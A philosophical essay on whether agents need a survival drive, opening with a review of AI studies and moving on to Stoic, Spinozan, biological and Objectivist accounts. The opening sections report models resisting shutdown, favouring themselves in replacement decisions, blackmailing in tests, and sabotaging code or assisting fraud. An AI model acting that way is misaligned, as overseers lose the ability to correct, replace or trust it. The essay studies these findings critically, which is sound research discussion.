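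Pursuit of the task can't explain GPT-4o's reluctance, but unclear instructions could, because the model may have taken the warning about the poison as a reason to abandon the task. The model may also have been imitating people, since the prompt asked each character to describe its "thoughts and feelings", and Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to survival-minded reasoning in human writing. Only the character was in danger, and the language model would still be there after the character died, so the character's reluctance doesn't show that the model feared for itself.

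### The same upgrade from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models that had no unfinished task to protect. They asked each model whether to replace an AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the current system and once as its replacement. A consistent model would give the same answer both times. Thirteen of the models favoured their assigned system both times in more than 40 per cent of cases. They often cited the costs of switching when they were the current system, then dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

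The models argued for whichever system they were assigned, so they can't have been protecting one particular system. This is what we would expect from imitation. The bias also depended on how the researchers described the replacement. When they called it a fine-tuned version of the current system, one model's rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent, and the rate for its extended-reasoning version fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the models' choices and not the motives behind them.

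They also doubt that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate shows good judgement. When they used real test results, it agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with weaker scores. Companies decide which models keep running, and they may well prefer one that doesn't resist, so a strong survival drive could even get a language model retired sooner. Omar, by contrast, might expect a system that accepts replacement so readily to disappear quickly.

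### Can the tests rule out a survival instinct?

Chin concludes that the behaviour "does not stem from survival instincts" but from pursuing a goal with the necessary tools and an awareness of the situation. If an instinct can't be learned, this is true almost by definition, because language models get their behaviour from training. It is harder to say whether training has given some of them a survival drive.

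The evidence that Chin reviews doesn't rule out a survival drive. In most of those tests, staying in operation would also have helped the model with its assigned goal, so a model could have acted the same way with or without a survival drive. Elsewhere in the paper, Chin says only that none of the findings demonstrates such a drive. That is correct, but it is a weaker claim than saying there isn't one.

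Chin's explanation also leaves out training. In Palisade's first trials, the Claude and Gemini models had the same maths problems, tools and warning as o3, yet they nearly always complied. A goal, tools and awareness therefore aren't enough to produce the behaviour, and something about how developers trained the models must matter too. Anthropic's retraining supports this, because it changed what Claude did in the same kind of scenario. Fear is part of a rat, even though the rat freezes when it smells a fox and carries on eating when it doesn't. So the fact that changing the environment changes the models' behaviour doesn't establish Chin's claim that the behaviour comes from incentives in the environment.

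Chin also suggests that if training removes the blackmail, a motive to defend the model's aims will come back in another form. The evidence is a later report, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes newer models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These are serious failures, but it is hard to see how coaching a whistleblower would keep a model running.

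Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for self-preservation in models up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible", meaning that it was positive but had serious limitations. They relied on two studies, one of them Anthropic's blackmail tests, and concluded that these could not distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler responses to how the scenarios were designed. They added that neither study looked for subtler forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources well before any threat appeared.

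The best support for Chin's conclusion comes from an experiment the review doesn't cite, in which Google DeepMind's researchers shut the models down after they had finished their maths. But it tested only three models, all from 2025, and they may not have believed anything was at stake. In a more convincing version, a model would have finished its work, have good reason to think the shutdown was real and permanent, and have no instruction about whether to allow it. If it still resisted, and kept resisting when the researchers changed the scenario, a survival drive would become a much more likely explanation.

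## Does every living thing strive to preserve itself?

Researchers disagree about whether any language model has a survival drive, but hardly anyone doubts that a kitten has one. Ancient Greek philosophers disagreed about whether self-preservation is an animal's first drive. The Epicureans and the Stoics, rival schools that began in Athens around 300 BCE, both thought that newborns show what is natural, because nobody has had time to teach them anything. The Epicureans concluded that an animal first seeks pleasure, and the Stoics that it first seeks to preserve itself.

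In *De Finibus Book I* (Rackham's translation, 1931), the Roman statesman Cicero has Torquatus argue for the Epicurean view that every animal seeks pleasure and recoils from pain as soon as it is born. Torquatus thinks this needs no proof because anyone can see it, just as they can see that snow is white. On this view, animals stay alive largely because avoiding pain tends to keep them from harm. Torquatus doesn't treat life as worth having for its own sake. If pain becomes unbearable, he says, we may leave life as we would leave a theatre when the play no longer pleases us.

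In Book III of Cicero's *De Finibus*, Cato, speaking for the Stoics, claims that infants want what is good for their health and reject what is bad for it before they have ever felt pleasure or pain. He concludes that they must already be attached to their own constitution, meaning the natural condition of their body and mind. The Stoics called this attachment *oikeiōsis*, which translators generally render as "orientation" or "appropriation", according to *Stoic ethics*.

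Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated in 1925), preserves a more abstract argument from Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school. Nature could have made an animal hostile to itself, indifferent to itself or attached to itself. Chrysippus thought the first two unlikely, which left the third. This will persuade only those who share his belief that nature looks after what it makes. The Stoics added that pleasure, if animals feel it at all, is a by-product that comes after an animal finds what suits it. They compared pleasure to the bloom on a thriving plant, since plants manage their lives without sensation.

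### The toddler, the tortoise and the hawk

The best evidence on the Stoic side is in Seneca's *On Instinct in Animals*, a letter from the first century CE. A child learning to stand falls over, cries and gets up again. If avoiding pain were its first aim, it would stay on the floor. A tortoise on its back feels no pain, Seneca says, yet it rocks until it is upright.

Seneca also points out that hens run from a hawk but not from a peacock, which is much bigger, and that chicks fear cats but not dogs. They show these fears before they have ever been caught, and the fears do not increase with age. He infers that animals are born with a desire to preserve themselves, and writes that they "could not survive except by desiring to do so". This is essentially Omar's reply to Ruth.

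Torquatus can answer the toddler example, since he allows that people accept pain for the sake of a greater pleasure, and standing up may be a great pleasure at that age. But it is hard to believe that a one-year-old has weighed the two. The example is also awkward for the Stoics, because a baby that cared only about staying alive would do better to crawl. The child seems to want the full use of its body, which is closer to what the Stoics meant. Cato remarks that anyone would rather have sound limbs than deformed ones that worked equally well. So the impulse the Stoics described is toward more than survival, and evidence for it isn't necessarily evidence of a wish to go on existing.

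Later experiments complicated the evidence for both schools. In the 1970s the physiologist Jacob Steiner put drops of liquid on the tongues of newborns who had not yet been fed. The babies relaxed and licked their lips at something sweet, and grimaced at something bitter. This seems to support Epicurus, since they were responding to the taste, and a calorie-free sweetener can also soothe a crying newborn. But babies born without most of the brain above the brainstem made the same faces, so the faces don't prove that a newborn feels pleasure.

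In the early 1960s, the biologist Wolfgang Schleidt flew cardboard shapes over young turkeys and found that they were most alarmed by whichever shape they had seen least often. A farmyard hen sees geese every day and hawks very rarely. Seneca mentions that the hawk is unfamiliar to her, but he did not suspect that this might explain her fear. Some of her wariness is probably still unlearned, but it may be a wariness of anything strange overhead that involves no idea of death.

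Seneca's explanation requires a chick to sense that it is made of flesh, work out what can cut or crush flesh, and identify the animals equipped to do it. That seems like too much for a day-old chick to know. He was more convincing when he answered a critic who objected that babies can't understand anything as abstract as a "constitution". He replied that a child is dimly aware of its own constitution without knowing what the word means.

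Cicero was not satisfied with either school. In Book II he accepts that an infant is moved to preserve itself and not to seek pleasure, but he denies that animals are reliable judges of what is good, since their instincts can be faulty by nature, just as a stick can be crooked without anyone having bent it. Ward (2024), in *The Appeal to Nature in Cicero's De finibus*, reconstructs a further complaint against the Epicureans. Newborns seek the pleasure of quenching their thirst, so their behavior is no evidence for the different pleasure Epicurus told adults to aim at, the state of not being thirsty or in pain. Cicero even suggests that "self-preservation" would be a better name for this second pleasure.

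### Caution without fear

The Stoics classed fear, including the fear of death, as a passion. Diogenes Laertius reports that Zeno, who founded the school, defined a passion as an irrational and unnatural movement of the soul, or an impulse in excess, and that Chrysippus held that passions are judgements. The Stoics defined fear as the expectation of something evil. They thought only vice was evil, and counted death, like poverty and illness, among the "indifferents", which make no difference to happiness. In their view, then, anyone who is afraid to die is mistaken about what is bad.

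A puppy can't make that mistake because it makes no judgements. It has the impulse to preserve itself but, strictly speaking, no passions. (Roman writers were less strict about this, since Cato says that infants are "afraid of destruction" and Seneca says that no animal is free from the fear of death.) On this account the survival instinct is not an emotion, but people who reason badly about the instinct have the emotion as well.

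The Stoic sage is therefore very like Ruth's rational being. He never fears death, yet he goes on eating, sleeping and watching the road. Life and health are "preferred" indifferents, which it is reasonable to choose when nothing more important is at stake, and the Stoics counted looking after one's health as a duty in all circumstances. Cato compares this attitude to that of an archer whose real aim is to do everything possible to shoot straight. Hitting the target is worth choosing, but the archer's success does not depend on it. In place of fear the sage has caution, which the Stoics defined as rational avoidance, and he avoids danger as reliably as anyone else. Hume would probably say that this caution is a calm love of life that the Stoics have mistaken for reason.

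The instinct also loses its authority as a person grows up. Cato says that self-preservation introduces us to wisdom, which we may come to value more, just as people often value a new friend more than the person who introduced them. An adult may then judge that it is time to die. Diogenes Laertius lists as acceptable reasons the good of one's country or friends, and intolerable pain, mutilation or incurable disease. In *Book III* Cato says the decision depends on whether a life contains, or will contain, more of the things that accord with nature or more of their opposites. A happy sage might therefore have reason to die, while an unhappy fool in good health should go on living. A fragment on the Stoics' five reasons compares life to a party that guests may have good grounds for leaving. This reasoning depends on people judging their own prospects accurately, which someone in despair usually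 can't do.

So the Stoics made a universal claim only about where animals start. A person who chooses to die doesn't contradict it, because reason has taken over from the impulse. Cicero thought the Stoics hadn't justified this change. As Ward explains his objection, a newborn is attached to its whole self, including its body, but the Stoic adult cares for reason and virtue and treats the body as dispensable. If self-preservation can develop into that, it explains little about why adults stay alive.

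### Spinoza's proof

Piso, who speaks in Book V of Cicero's dialogue, thought it so obvious that every animal loves itself that anyone who denied it would get no hearing. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza tried to prove something stronger in Part III of his *Ethics* (1677), about everything there is and not just about animals. His argument runs:

1. Only an external cause can destroy a thing (Proposition 4). The definition of a thing states what the thing is, so it can't include anything that would do away with it.
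2. Two things can't belong to the same subject if one could destroy the other (Proposition 5). Otherwise the subject would contain the cause of its own destruction.
3. Each thing expresses, in a limited way, the power of God, whom Spinoza identifies with nature. It opposes whatever could take its existence away. So each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to persevere in its being (Proposition 6).
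4. This striving is nothing other than the thing's actual essence (Proposition 7).

The Latin word for this striving is *conatus*. In a note to Proposition 9, Spinoza calls it "appetite" when it involves both mind and body, and defines desire as appetite together with consciousness of it. Desire, joy and sadness are his three basic emotions, from which he derives all the others.

If Spinoza is right, Ruth and Omar have been describing the same thing. The wish to live is an emotion, as she says, but it is also a condition of existing, as he says. It is what the person is, so a rational being could not lose it and still exist.

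However, this isn't the emotion Ruth had in mind. Spinoza says that appetite is the same whether or not we are aware of it, so the feeling isn't what keeps anyone alive. Fear, for him, is a kind of sadness about something uncertain, and he thinks we do better without it. He contrasts a sick man who forces down food he hates because he is afraid of dying with a healthy man who enjoys his dinner. Both are preserving themselves, but the healthy man does it without fear. Most modern theorists of emotion would also hesitate to count desire as an emotion, so the reconciliation depends partly on how Spinoza uses the word.

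Spinoza's argument depends even more on the third step. A boulder may contain nothing that could destroy it, but it doesn't follow that the boulder will do anything to stay in one piece when frost gets into its cracks. In *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984), Jonathan Bennett objected that Spinoza slides from one claim to its converse. Spinoza may have shown that what a thing does by its own nature won't destroy it, but he goes on as if he had shown that a thing will do whatever would help to preserve it. A boulder that does nothing satisfies the first claim but not the second.

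Reading "strives" modestly is one way to save the step, but it makes the claim too weak to explain animals. René Descartes had used the same Latin phrase, *quantum in se est* ("as far as it can"), in his law that a body stays in its present state unless something else changes it. A boulder does persevere in that sense. But a thirsty dog has to find water to stay alive, and if it simply continued in its present state, it would get thirstier.

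Don Garrett offered a stronger defence in *Spinoza's Conatus Argument* (2002). He points out that the proof relies on more than the fact that things don't destroy themselves. For Spinoza, a thing is "in" whatever causes and explains it. Only God is completely in himself, but an ordinary thing is in itself to some degree, and to that degree it brings about its own continued existence. This makes the argument much harder to fault on its own terms, but it gives readers who don't accept Spinoza's account of God and causation little reason to accept his conclusion about dogs.

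### A candle, a bomb and an octopus

The first step also has problems, because a burning candle uses itself up and a time bomb blows itself apart, apparently without outside help. Michael Della Rocca has replied to such cases on Spinoza's behalf that being lit is not part of what a candle is. Somebody lit it, so the cause of its destruction came from outside. One could say that the bomb is a clock and some explosive that a bomb-maker put together, and that only people's purposes make them a single thing.

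A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, two small organs near the eyes, from females that had laid eggs. He reported in 1977 that the females abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived months longer than they otherwise would have. The glands that had been killing them had developed naturally, along with the rest of their bodies.

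Spinoza could say that the glands are not part of the octopus's essence, but if whatever destroys a thing is by definition outside its essence, no discovery could count against him. The first step would be true only because of how he uses "essence", and we could not use it to predict how long an octopus will live or what she will do.

Spinoza gives a similar reply about people in a note to Proposition 20 of Part IV. He says that nobody kills himself from the necessity of his own nature, and that an external cause always compels him, in one of three ways. Another person may physically force him to do it. He may accept death to avoid something worse, and Spinoza's example is Seneca, who killed himself on the orders of the emperor Nero. Or hidden external causes may so affect his imagination and body that he takes on a new nature contrary to his old one.

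The third of these has some merit. People who have come through a severe depression sometimes describe it as an illness that happened to them, and don't recognise what they wanted then as their own wish. But Spinoza calls the causes external because he thinks no internal cause is possible, and that is the claim in dispute. As with the octopus, he has explained the case away without giving any test that could have shown him to be wrong.

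Seneca raises a different difficulty, because he seems to have reasoned clearly. Steven Nadler argues in *Spinoza on Lying and Suicide* (2016) that Spinoza should and does leave room for rational suicide. This is easier to accept if "persevering in being" means keeping one's power to think and act rather than living as long as possible. A person could then refuse to do something that would save his life but ruin him as a rational agent. That would bring Spinoza close to the Stoics. It would also weaken the link between striving and survival, since someone could strive to persevere in his being and still choose a course he knew would end his life.

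### Self-preservation as a side effect

In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche warned physiologists not to treat self-preservation as the "cardinal" drive of organic beings. He wrote that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the most frequent indirect results. He called the supposed instinct a superfluous teleological principle, meaning an appeal to purposes that explains nothing further, and blamed Spinoza for it. A year later, in an addition to *The Gay Science*, he said that wanting only to preserve oneself is a sign of distress, and so he was not surprised that Spinoza, who had consumption, emphasized self-preservation.

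The insult doesn't bear on whether Spinoza was right, but the observation about side effects is a good one. A child who runs about all afternoon grows stronger and may live longer, though she didn't run for that reason. The woman who eats dinner because she is hungry also keeps herself alive. We can't infer that an animal has a motive to stay alive just because its behaviour keeps it alive.

Nietzsche's alternative, a universal drive to discharge strength, is no better supported. If a drive for self-preservation is an unnecessary purpose to attribute to living things, his drive looks like another. It also doesn't fit some of the simplest organisms. In rich broth, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* grows and divides until the food runs out, much as he would expect. But when it starves, it can divide into two unequal parts. The larger part wraps the smaller one in a tough coat and then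 bursts, leaving a spore that doesn't feed, move or grow and can lie dormant for years. The spore discharges no strength, and its coat seems to serve only to help it survive. But the larger part destroys itself in the process, so the example doesn't give Spinoza's view much support either.

### Eleven months of care and three weeks of mating

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection explains why a bacterium would act to preserve itself. Selection favours inherited traits that leave more copies of themselves in later generations. Staying alive usually helps with that, but where it doesn't, selection does not favour traits that protect the individual.

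The clearest cases among mammals are the antechinuses, mouse-sized Australian marsupials. The males are almost a year old when the mating season begins. For two or three weeks they look for females and mate, sometimes for up to fourteen hours at a stretch, and they sleep and eat less than usual. Their stress hormones rise so high that their immune systems fail and their stomachs bleed. By the end of the season every male in the population is normally dead, while some females live to breed in a second year. Males that researchers castrate or take into captivity beforehand can live well past the season, so the others don't die of old age.

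Suppose a careful male fathers four young in a season and has a one-in-ten chance of living to the next, when he has the same prospects again. He can expect about 4.4 young in his lifetime. A reckless male who fathers six and then dies does better, and leaves more sons who take after him. The careful male would do better only if his chance of surviving to another season were more than one in three. These figures are invented, but Diana Fisher and her colleagues argued in 2013 that the real males face a similar trade-off. The females all breed at once, so that their young are weaned when insects are plentiful, and each mates with several males. A male therefore has one short season of intense competition and gains little by saving himself for another.

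Animals can also pass on their genes by helping their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour a sacrifice when

*r* × *B* > *C*,

where *C* is what the sacrifice costs the animal in offspring, *B* is what the relatives gain, and *r* measures how closely they are related. When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, her barbed sting stays in its skin and tears out part of her abdomen, and she dies. A queen mates with a dozen or more males, so *r* between two workers averages only about 0.3. But a worker hardly ever has offspring of her own, and in summer she lives for about six weeks anyway. She has very little to lose, so even a small benefit to the colony can be enough.

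Workers of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* risk their lives without an attacker to provoke them, whereas a bee's sting might be explained as a kind of rage in which the bee doesn't foresee the result. Every evening the colony closes its nest, and between one and eight workers stay outside to hide the entrance with sand. Adam Tofilski and his colleagues reported in 2008 that most of the ants left outside, which had been in no danger until then, did not live until morning.

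### How much of the claim is left

Spinoza held that every single thing strives to persevere. That would include boulders, so either "striving" means almost nothing or the claim depends on his metaphysics. The narrower claim that every living thing puts its own preservation first is false. The male antechinus, a small marsupial, mates so intensely in its only breeding season that it dies.

It is much safer to claim only that every living thing spends at least part of its life maintaining itself. The male antechinus spends eleven months finding insects and hiding from owls before he dies, and even the sterile worker bee feeds herself before she stings. There are two good reasons to expect this. Unlike a rock, an organism falls apart if it does nothing, at least when it isn't dormant. All of its ancestors also lived long enough to reproduce, and it has inherited much of what kept them alive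 until then. The dispositions it inherits worked well enough until breeding was over, but Seneca was wrong to think that they had to add up to a desire to survive. A bacterium has no such desire so far as anyone can tell, and the ant has apparently inherited a disposition to stay out all night, which works against its own survival.

Only the first of these reasons could apply to Ruth's rational being, and only if it was built like an organism, as Hans Jonas and others have thought an agent must be. It has no ancestors to inherit anything from. If it looks after itself, that will be because its designer gave it the disposition or because it has worked out that it needs to.

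## Must an agent have its own existence at stake?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that only living things could have goals of their own. His argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) starts from metabolism. A boulder stays the same boulder by keeping the same matter, while a dog stays the same dog even though it takes in new matter and gets rid of old matter all its life. The dog doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it dies if it stops exchanging them.

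Jonas concluded that an organism exists only because of what it does. Since it can fail to keep itself in existence, things can be good or bad for it, and he thought that purposes begin here. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, so he thought that nothing could matter to it. His view goes further than Omar's prediction because it implies that a being that didn't have to look after itself would never have wanted anything.

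Jonas also thought emotion has a function. A plant absorbs what it needs at its surface, but a fox may have to cross a field and wait an hour to catch a rabbit. He thought desire keeps the fox going while the rabbit is out of reach, much as fear keeps the rabbit running. If so, Ruth and Omar are both right about foxes. But bacteria also travel to their food, so needing to travel doesn't by itself show that an organism feels anything.

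### A bacterium in a drop of sugar water

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly how living things depend on themselves. They called a system autopoietic, or self-making, if its processes produce the parts that carry them out, along with the boundary that holds those parts together. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars, while other companies build the factory.

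Suppose an *E. coli* bacterium is in a drop of water with more sugar on one side than the other. It meets Jonas's condition because it has to take in sugar or another nutrient to keep repairing itself. It is also autopoietic because it uses the sugar to build enzymes and membrane, the enzymes run the reactions that build both, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together for those reactions to work.

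Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that autopoiesis alone can't explain how one situation could be better for a system than another, because a system either is autopoietic or has broken down. We can imagine a cell that survives a mild shortage of sugar and dies in a severe one, but does nothing differently as the shortage gets worse. Di Paolo added a condition he called adaptivity, which requires the system to detect that it is heading towards breakdown and act to change course.

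*E. coli* seems to meet this condition as well. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the amount of sugar around it with the amount a few seconds earlier. If the amount is rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble, so it swims further toward higher concentrations of sugar than away from them and gradually ends up where there is more.

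However, the bacterium mostly measures sugar rather than its own state. (*E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to its energy supply, which fits Di Paolo's condition better.) In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants which had lost the ability to use galactose, a sugar, still swam towards it. The need to survive may explain why bacteria have sugar receptors, but the receptors can keep steering a bacterium when they no longer help it survive.

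Maturana and Varela originally denied that their theory gave organisms purposes, which they thought existed only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that a self-making system has its own purpose, which is to continue existing. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) therefore warn that calling the later theory "autopoietic" may be misleading, because it extends the original and perhaps departs from it. *Living systems* compares the two approaches and examines whether living things differ from the rest of nature in a way that justifies speaking of purpose and value. The philosopher Nathaniel Barrett objects that Weber and Varela left the meaning of "value" unclear, and that adding adaptivity did not clarify it.

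Even if sugar is good for the bacterium, this shows only that self-maintenance is one way for things to matter to something, whereas Jonas's argument requires it to be the only way.

### The robot that nothing can hurt

The Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand did argue that it is the only way. Rand (1961), in *The Objectivist Ethics*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep.
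2. Acting for a goal requires an alternative, so that it makes a difference whether one acts.
3. The fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. Other matter changes its form but never goes out of existence.
4. So only living things can have values, and the ultimate value of each is its own life.

To support this, she imagines a robot that moves and acts but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. She thinks it would have nothing to gain or lose, and therefore no interests or goals.

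The third step is doubtful even for ordinary robots. If the courier runs out of power in the street and thieves strip it for parts, the metal still exists but the courier doesn't, just as a dead dog's matter still exists but the dog doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* reports the objection that real robots can come to harm through their own failures, so they could have values by Rand's standard. Anyone who agrees with her about the indestructible robot might therefore have to admit that the courier has values.

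Rand also disagreed with the Stoics about people. "An instinct of self-preservation is precisely what man does not possess," according to the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Instinct*. By "instinct" she meant an automatic form of knowledge that never makes mistakes. By that definition, the hen's fear of hawks probably isn't an instinct either. She also denied that the desire to live is automatic, and said that being afraid of death is not the same as loving life. Yet she accepted that people are born with a capacity for pleasure and pain, which she called an "automatic guardian" of life. That capacity is a survival drive in the sense used here, so Rand did not really deny that people have one. She was right, though, that it doesn't give them all the knowledge they need to survive, such as how to grow wheat.

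For Rand, whether to live is therefore a choice, and every "must" depends on it. You must eat, for example, only if you want to survive. Harry Binswanger, an associate of hers, explains that the choice comes before morality, so we can't say that anyone ought to make it. *Is Life the Ultimate Value* finds a tension between resting an ethical theory on a choice made before reasoning and claiming that the theory is objectively binding. The choice would also be odd, because a person who hadn't yet made it would have no values to base it on.

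### Nozick's machine and Binswanger's stones

The American philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Rand in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015) sets out and attacks his objections. One objection is that someone might program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it.

We could imagine an indestructible robot nurse whose only aim is that her patients recover. Nothing that happens to a patient can hurt her, but the patient may still die, and good care makes that less likely. She therefore faces an alternative, and her actions affect the outcome. Rand was right that such a robot has nothing to lose, in the sense that she cannot be harmed, but things can still go wrong by the standard of her aim. People have goals of this kind too, including the woman who bought life insurance for her children.

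Nozick also asked why life should be a value just because nobody can have values without it. If having values is itself valuable, and whatever makes a value possible is therefore valuable too, then cancer would be valuable, since people value a cure for it only because it exists. A defender of Rand could exclude cancer by counting only what is necessary for *all* values. But then being mortal would be as valuable as being alive, because Rand held that only something that can be destroyed can have values.

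His third objection was that someone might choose a different ultimate end, such as death. Conjectures and Refutations answers that death is easy to achieve and requires little thought. It also reprints an answer from Elliot Temple, who points out that someone who wanted as much death as possible in the universe would need space travel, and would have to stay alive and keep the peace for a very long time to develop it. This instrumental argument for survival helps Nozick more than Rand, because this person would be staying alive as a means to death.

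Binswanger gave a more substantial reply in a 1977 letter to Nozick, which the Objectivist blog Check Your Premises later published. He imagines the indestructible robot gathering stones into piles and leaving footprints as it moves, and asks what makes the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect. He compares the heart, which circulates blood and also makes a thumping noise. We call circulation its function partly because it benefits the organism, while the noise does not. Nothing benefits the robot, so he concludes that none of its effects are goals.

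We can also tell a goal from an effect, without considering what is good for anyone, by interfering with each and seeing whether the robot restores it. If we scatter the stones, the robot gathers them again, and if we put a wall in its path, it goes round. If we sweep away its footprints, it doesn't come back to replace them. William James used a similar test when he compared Romeo with iron filings. If a card separates the filings from a magnet, they press against it for ever, whereas Romeo climbs the garden wall to get to Juliet.

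Binswanger could say that we have only found out where the robot's movements tend to end up, and that a real goal must make a difference *to* the robot, but that second claim is what he set out to prove. Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* similarly argues that Rand's first premise begs the question, because some of her opponents think that things can be valuable without being valuable to anybody.

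Binswanger also argues that nobody has any time to spare from survival. Every pursuit uses energy and resources, so he thinks anything that doesn't help to keep a person alive counts against her life, even if ten minutes of it won't kill her. He is right that everything we do uses energy and resources, but that doesn't make survival the purpose of everything we do, just as driving wears down a car's tyres but hardly anyone drives for the sake of the tyres.

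### Staying alive and staying one person

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, argues that agents have to maintain themselves in a different sense. In *Self-constitution* (2009), she says that a giraffe is always making itself into a giraffe by turning leaves into giraffe, and that a person similarly has to make herself into an agent by acting. The *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* explains that to act is to constitute yourself as the cause of some end. You must take suitable means to that end, and your action must come from you, not merely from some force at work inside you.

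One of her examples is a student called Jeremy, who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then sees a book in a shop window and goes in to look for it. Before he finds it, he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, and by then his head hurts too much for him to study. Jeremy has followed one reasonable impulse after another and accomplished nothing. His body is fine apart from the headache, but he has hardly existed as an agent that evening.

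Bodily survival doesn't guarantee that the same agent persists. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) gives the example of people in a permanent coma, who are alive but no longer agents. He adds that someone might turn into one of Strawson's Weather Watchers, imagined beings who have thoughts and desires but cannot act. It is harder to say whether an agent could outlast its body, though a program that engineers moved to a new computer halfway through a calculation might be an example. Korsgaard's argument is about the agent and gives no one a reason to keep the body going for longer than the agent needs it.

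Korsgaard's general approach, which philosophers call constitutivism, is to try to derive what we ought to do from what it takes to be an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects by imagining a "shmagent", who behaves very much like an agent but doesn't aim to constitute himself. When Korsgaard tells him that what he does won't count as action, he replies, "But why should I be an agent?" The rules of chess govern how a player moves a knight but don't give anyone a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the same is true of the rules of agency.

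Ferrero replies that a person can stop playing chess while she considers whether to take it up again, but she can't stop being an agent while she considers whether to be one, because considering is something agents do. A shmagent who argues with us and asks for reasons is therefore already an agent. Enoch's answer to such replies is that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a person a reason to care about winning it. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent.

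Ferrero accepts that an agent may decide to end her own agency, even permanently. While she is deciding, she still has to weigh reasons, and if she goes ahead, she has to remain an agent until she has carried out the decision. This requires much less of her than a wish to go on existing. Ruth's rational being could fully meet Korsgaard's conditions for agency, remain a unified agent until it had finished its proof, and not care what happened to it a minute later.

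### A missile, an author and a man in a river

In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues cited a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with an intrinsic purpose. Similarly, a heat-seeking missile detects the heat of an aircraft's engine, compares its own course with the aircraft's, and turns to close the gap, adjusting its course when the aircraft turns. It would pass James's test, but reaching its goal destroys it. Some anti-ship missiles weave as they approach to avoid defensive fire, protecting themselves so that they can reach the target and explode there.

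Jonas answered Wiener by distinguishing between serving a purpose and having one. On his view, the missile serves the purposes of the people who built and fired it. If it locks on to a friendly aircraft, they will say it has gone wrong, but it is hard to see how anything has gone wrong for the missile.

This is persuasive about missiles, but the reason a missile's goal isn't its own can't simply be that somebody else supplied it. A girl may love chess because her father taught her to play so that he would have an opponent, but the love is still hers, even after he has lost interest. Natural selection supplied the bacterium's attraction to sugar, and the bacterium can't reconsider it any more than the missile can reconsider its target. If we say that the bacterium's goal is its own because the bacterium maintains itself, we assume that self-maintenance makes a goal one's own, which is what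 the missile example was supposed to help us test.

The missile may lack goals of its own for other reasons. It can't compare its target with anything else it might pursue, abandon it for a reason, or notice that the pilot has surrendered. Those abilities come in degrees, and a machine could have more of them without a metabolism.

The debate about current AI systems divides in much the same way. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that large language models are not autonomous agents, partly because such a model isn't a product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own norms or goals. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), Leonard Dung describes agency as a profile with several dimensions, such as goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system could score well on some of these while depending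 on a company to keep it running. Supporters of the two approaches may agree on most of the facts about a given model but disagree about whether an agent must make and maintain itself, or whether this is just one of many things an agent might do.

Some people also depend on others to stay alive. In 1995 a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, almost completely paralysed. Nurses fed him through a tube, washed him and turned him in bed. He wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking his left eyelid to choose each letter as an assistant recited the alphabet, and he died within days of its publication. The book was his own project, even though he depended on nurses to keep him alive.

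A defender of Jonas will point out that Bauby's blinking depended on a body that, with a great deal of help, was still maintaining itself, since its cells took in nutrients and made repairs. But every human action depends on such a body, so human cases can't settle whether self-maintenance makes a person's goals possible or only keeps the person alive to have them. Suppose surgeons could replace his cells, one at a time, with parts that did the same work and never needed food or repair. If he kept choosing letters as before, and kept correcting his assistant when she guessed a word wrongly, it would be strange to say that at some point he had stopped trying to write a book.

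Jonas might answer that the sentences would keep coming but nobody would care about them anymore. That would be a claim about feeling. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), that consciousness may depend on being alive. If Seth is right, the man with the replacement parts might feel nothing about his book. He could still have a goal, though, if desire is a disposition to act, as Smith holds. Man and Damasio's vulnerable robots raise the same difficulty.

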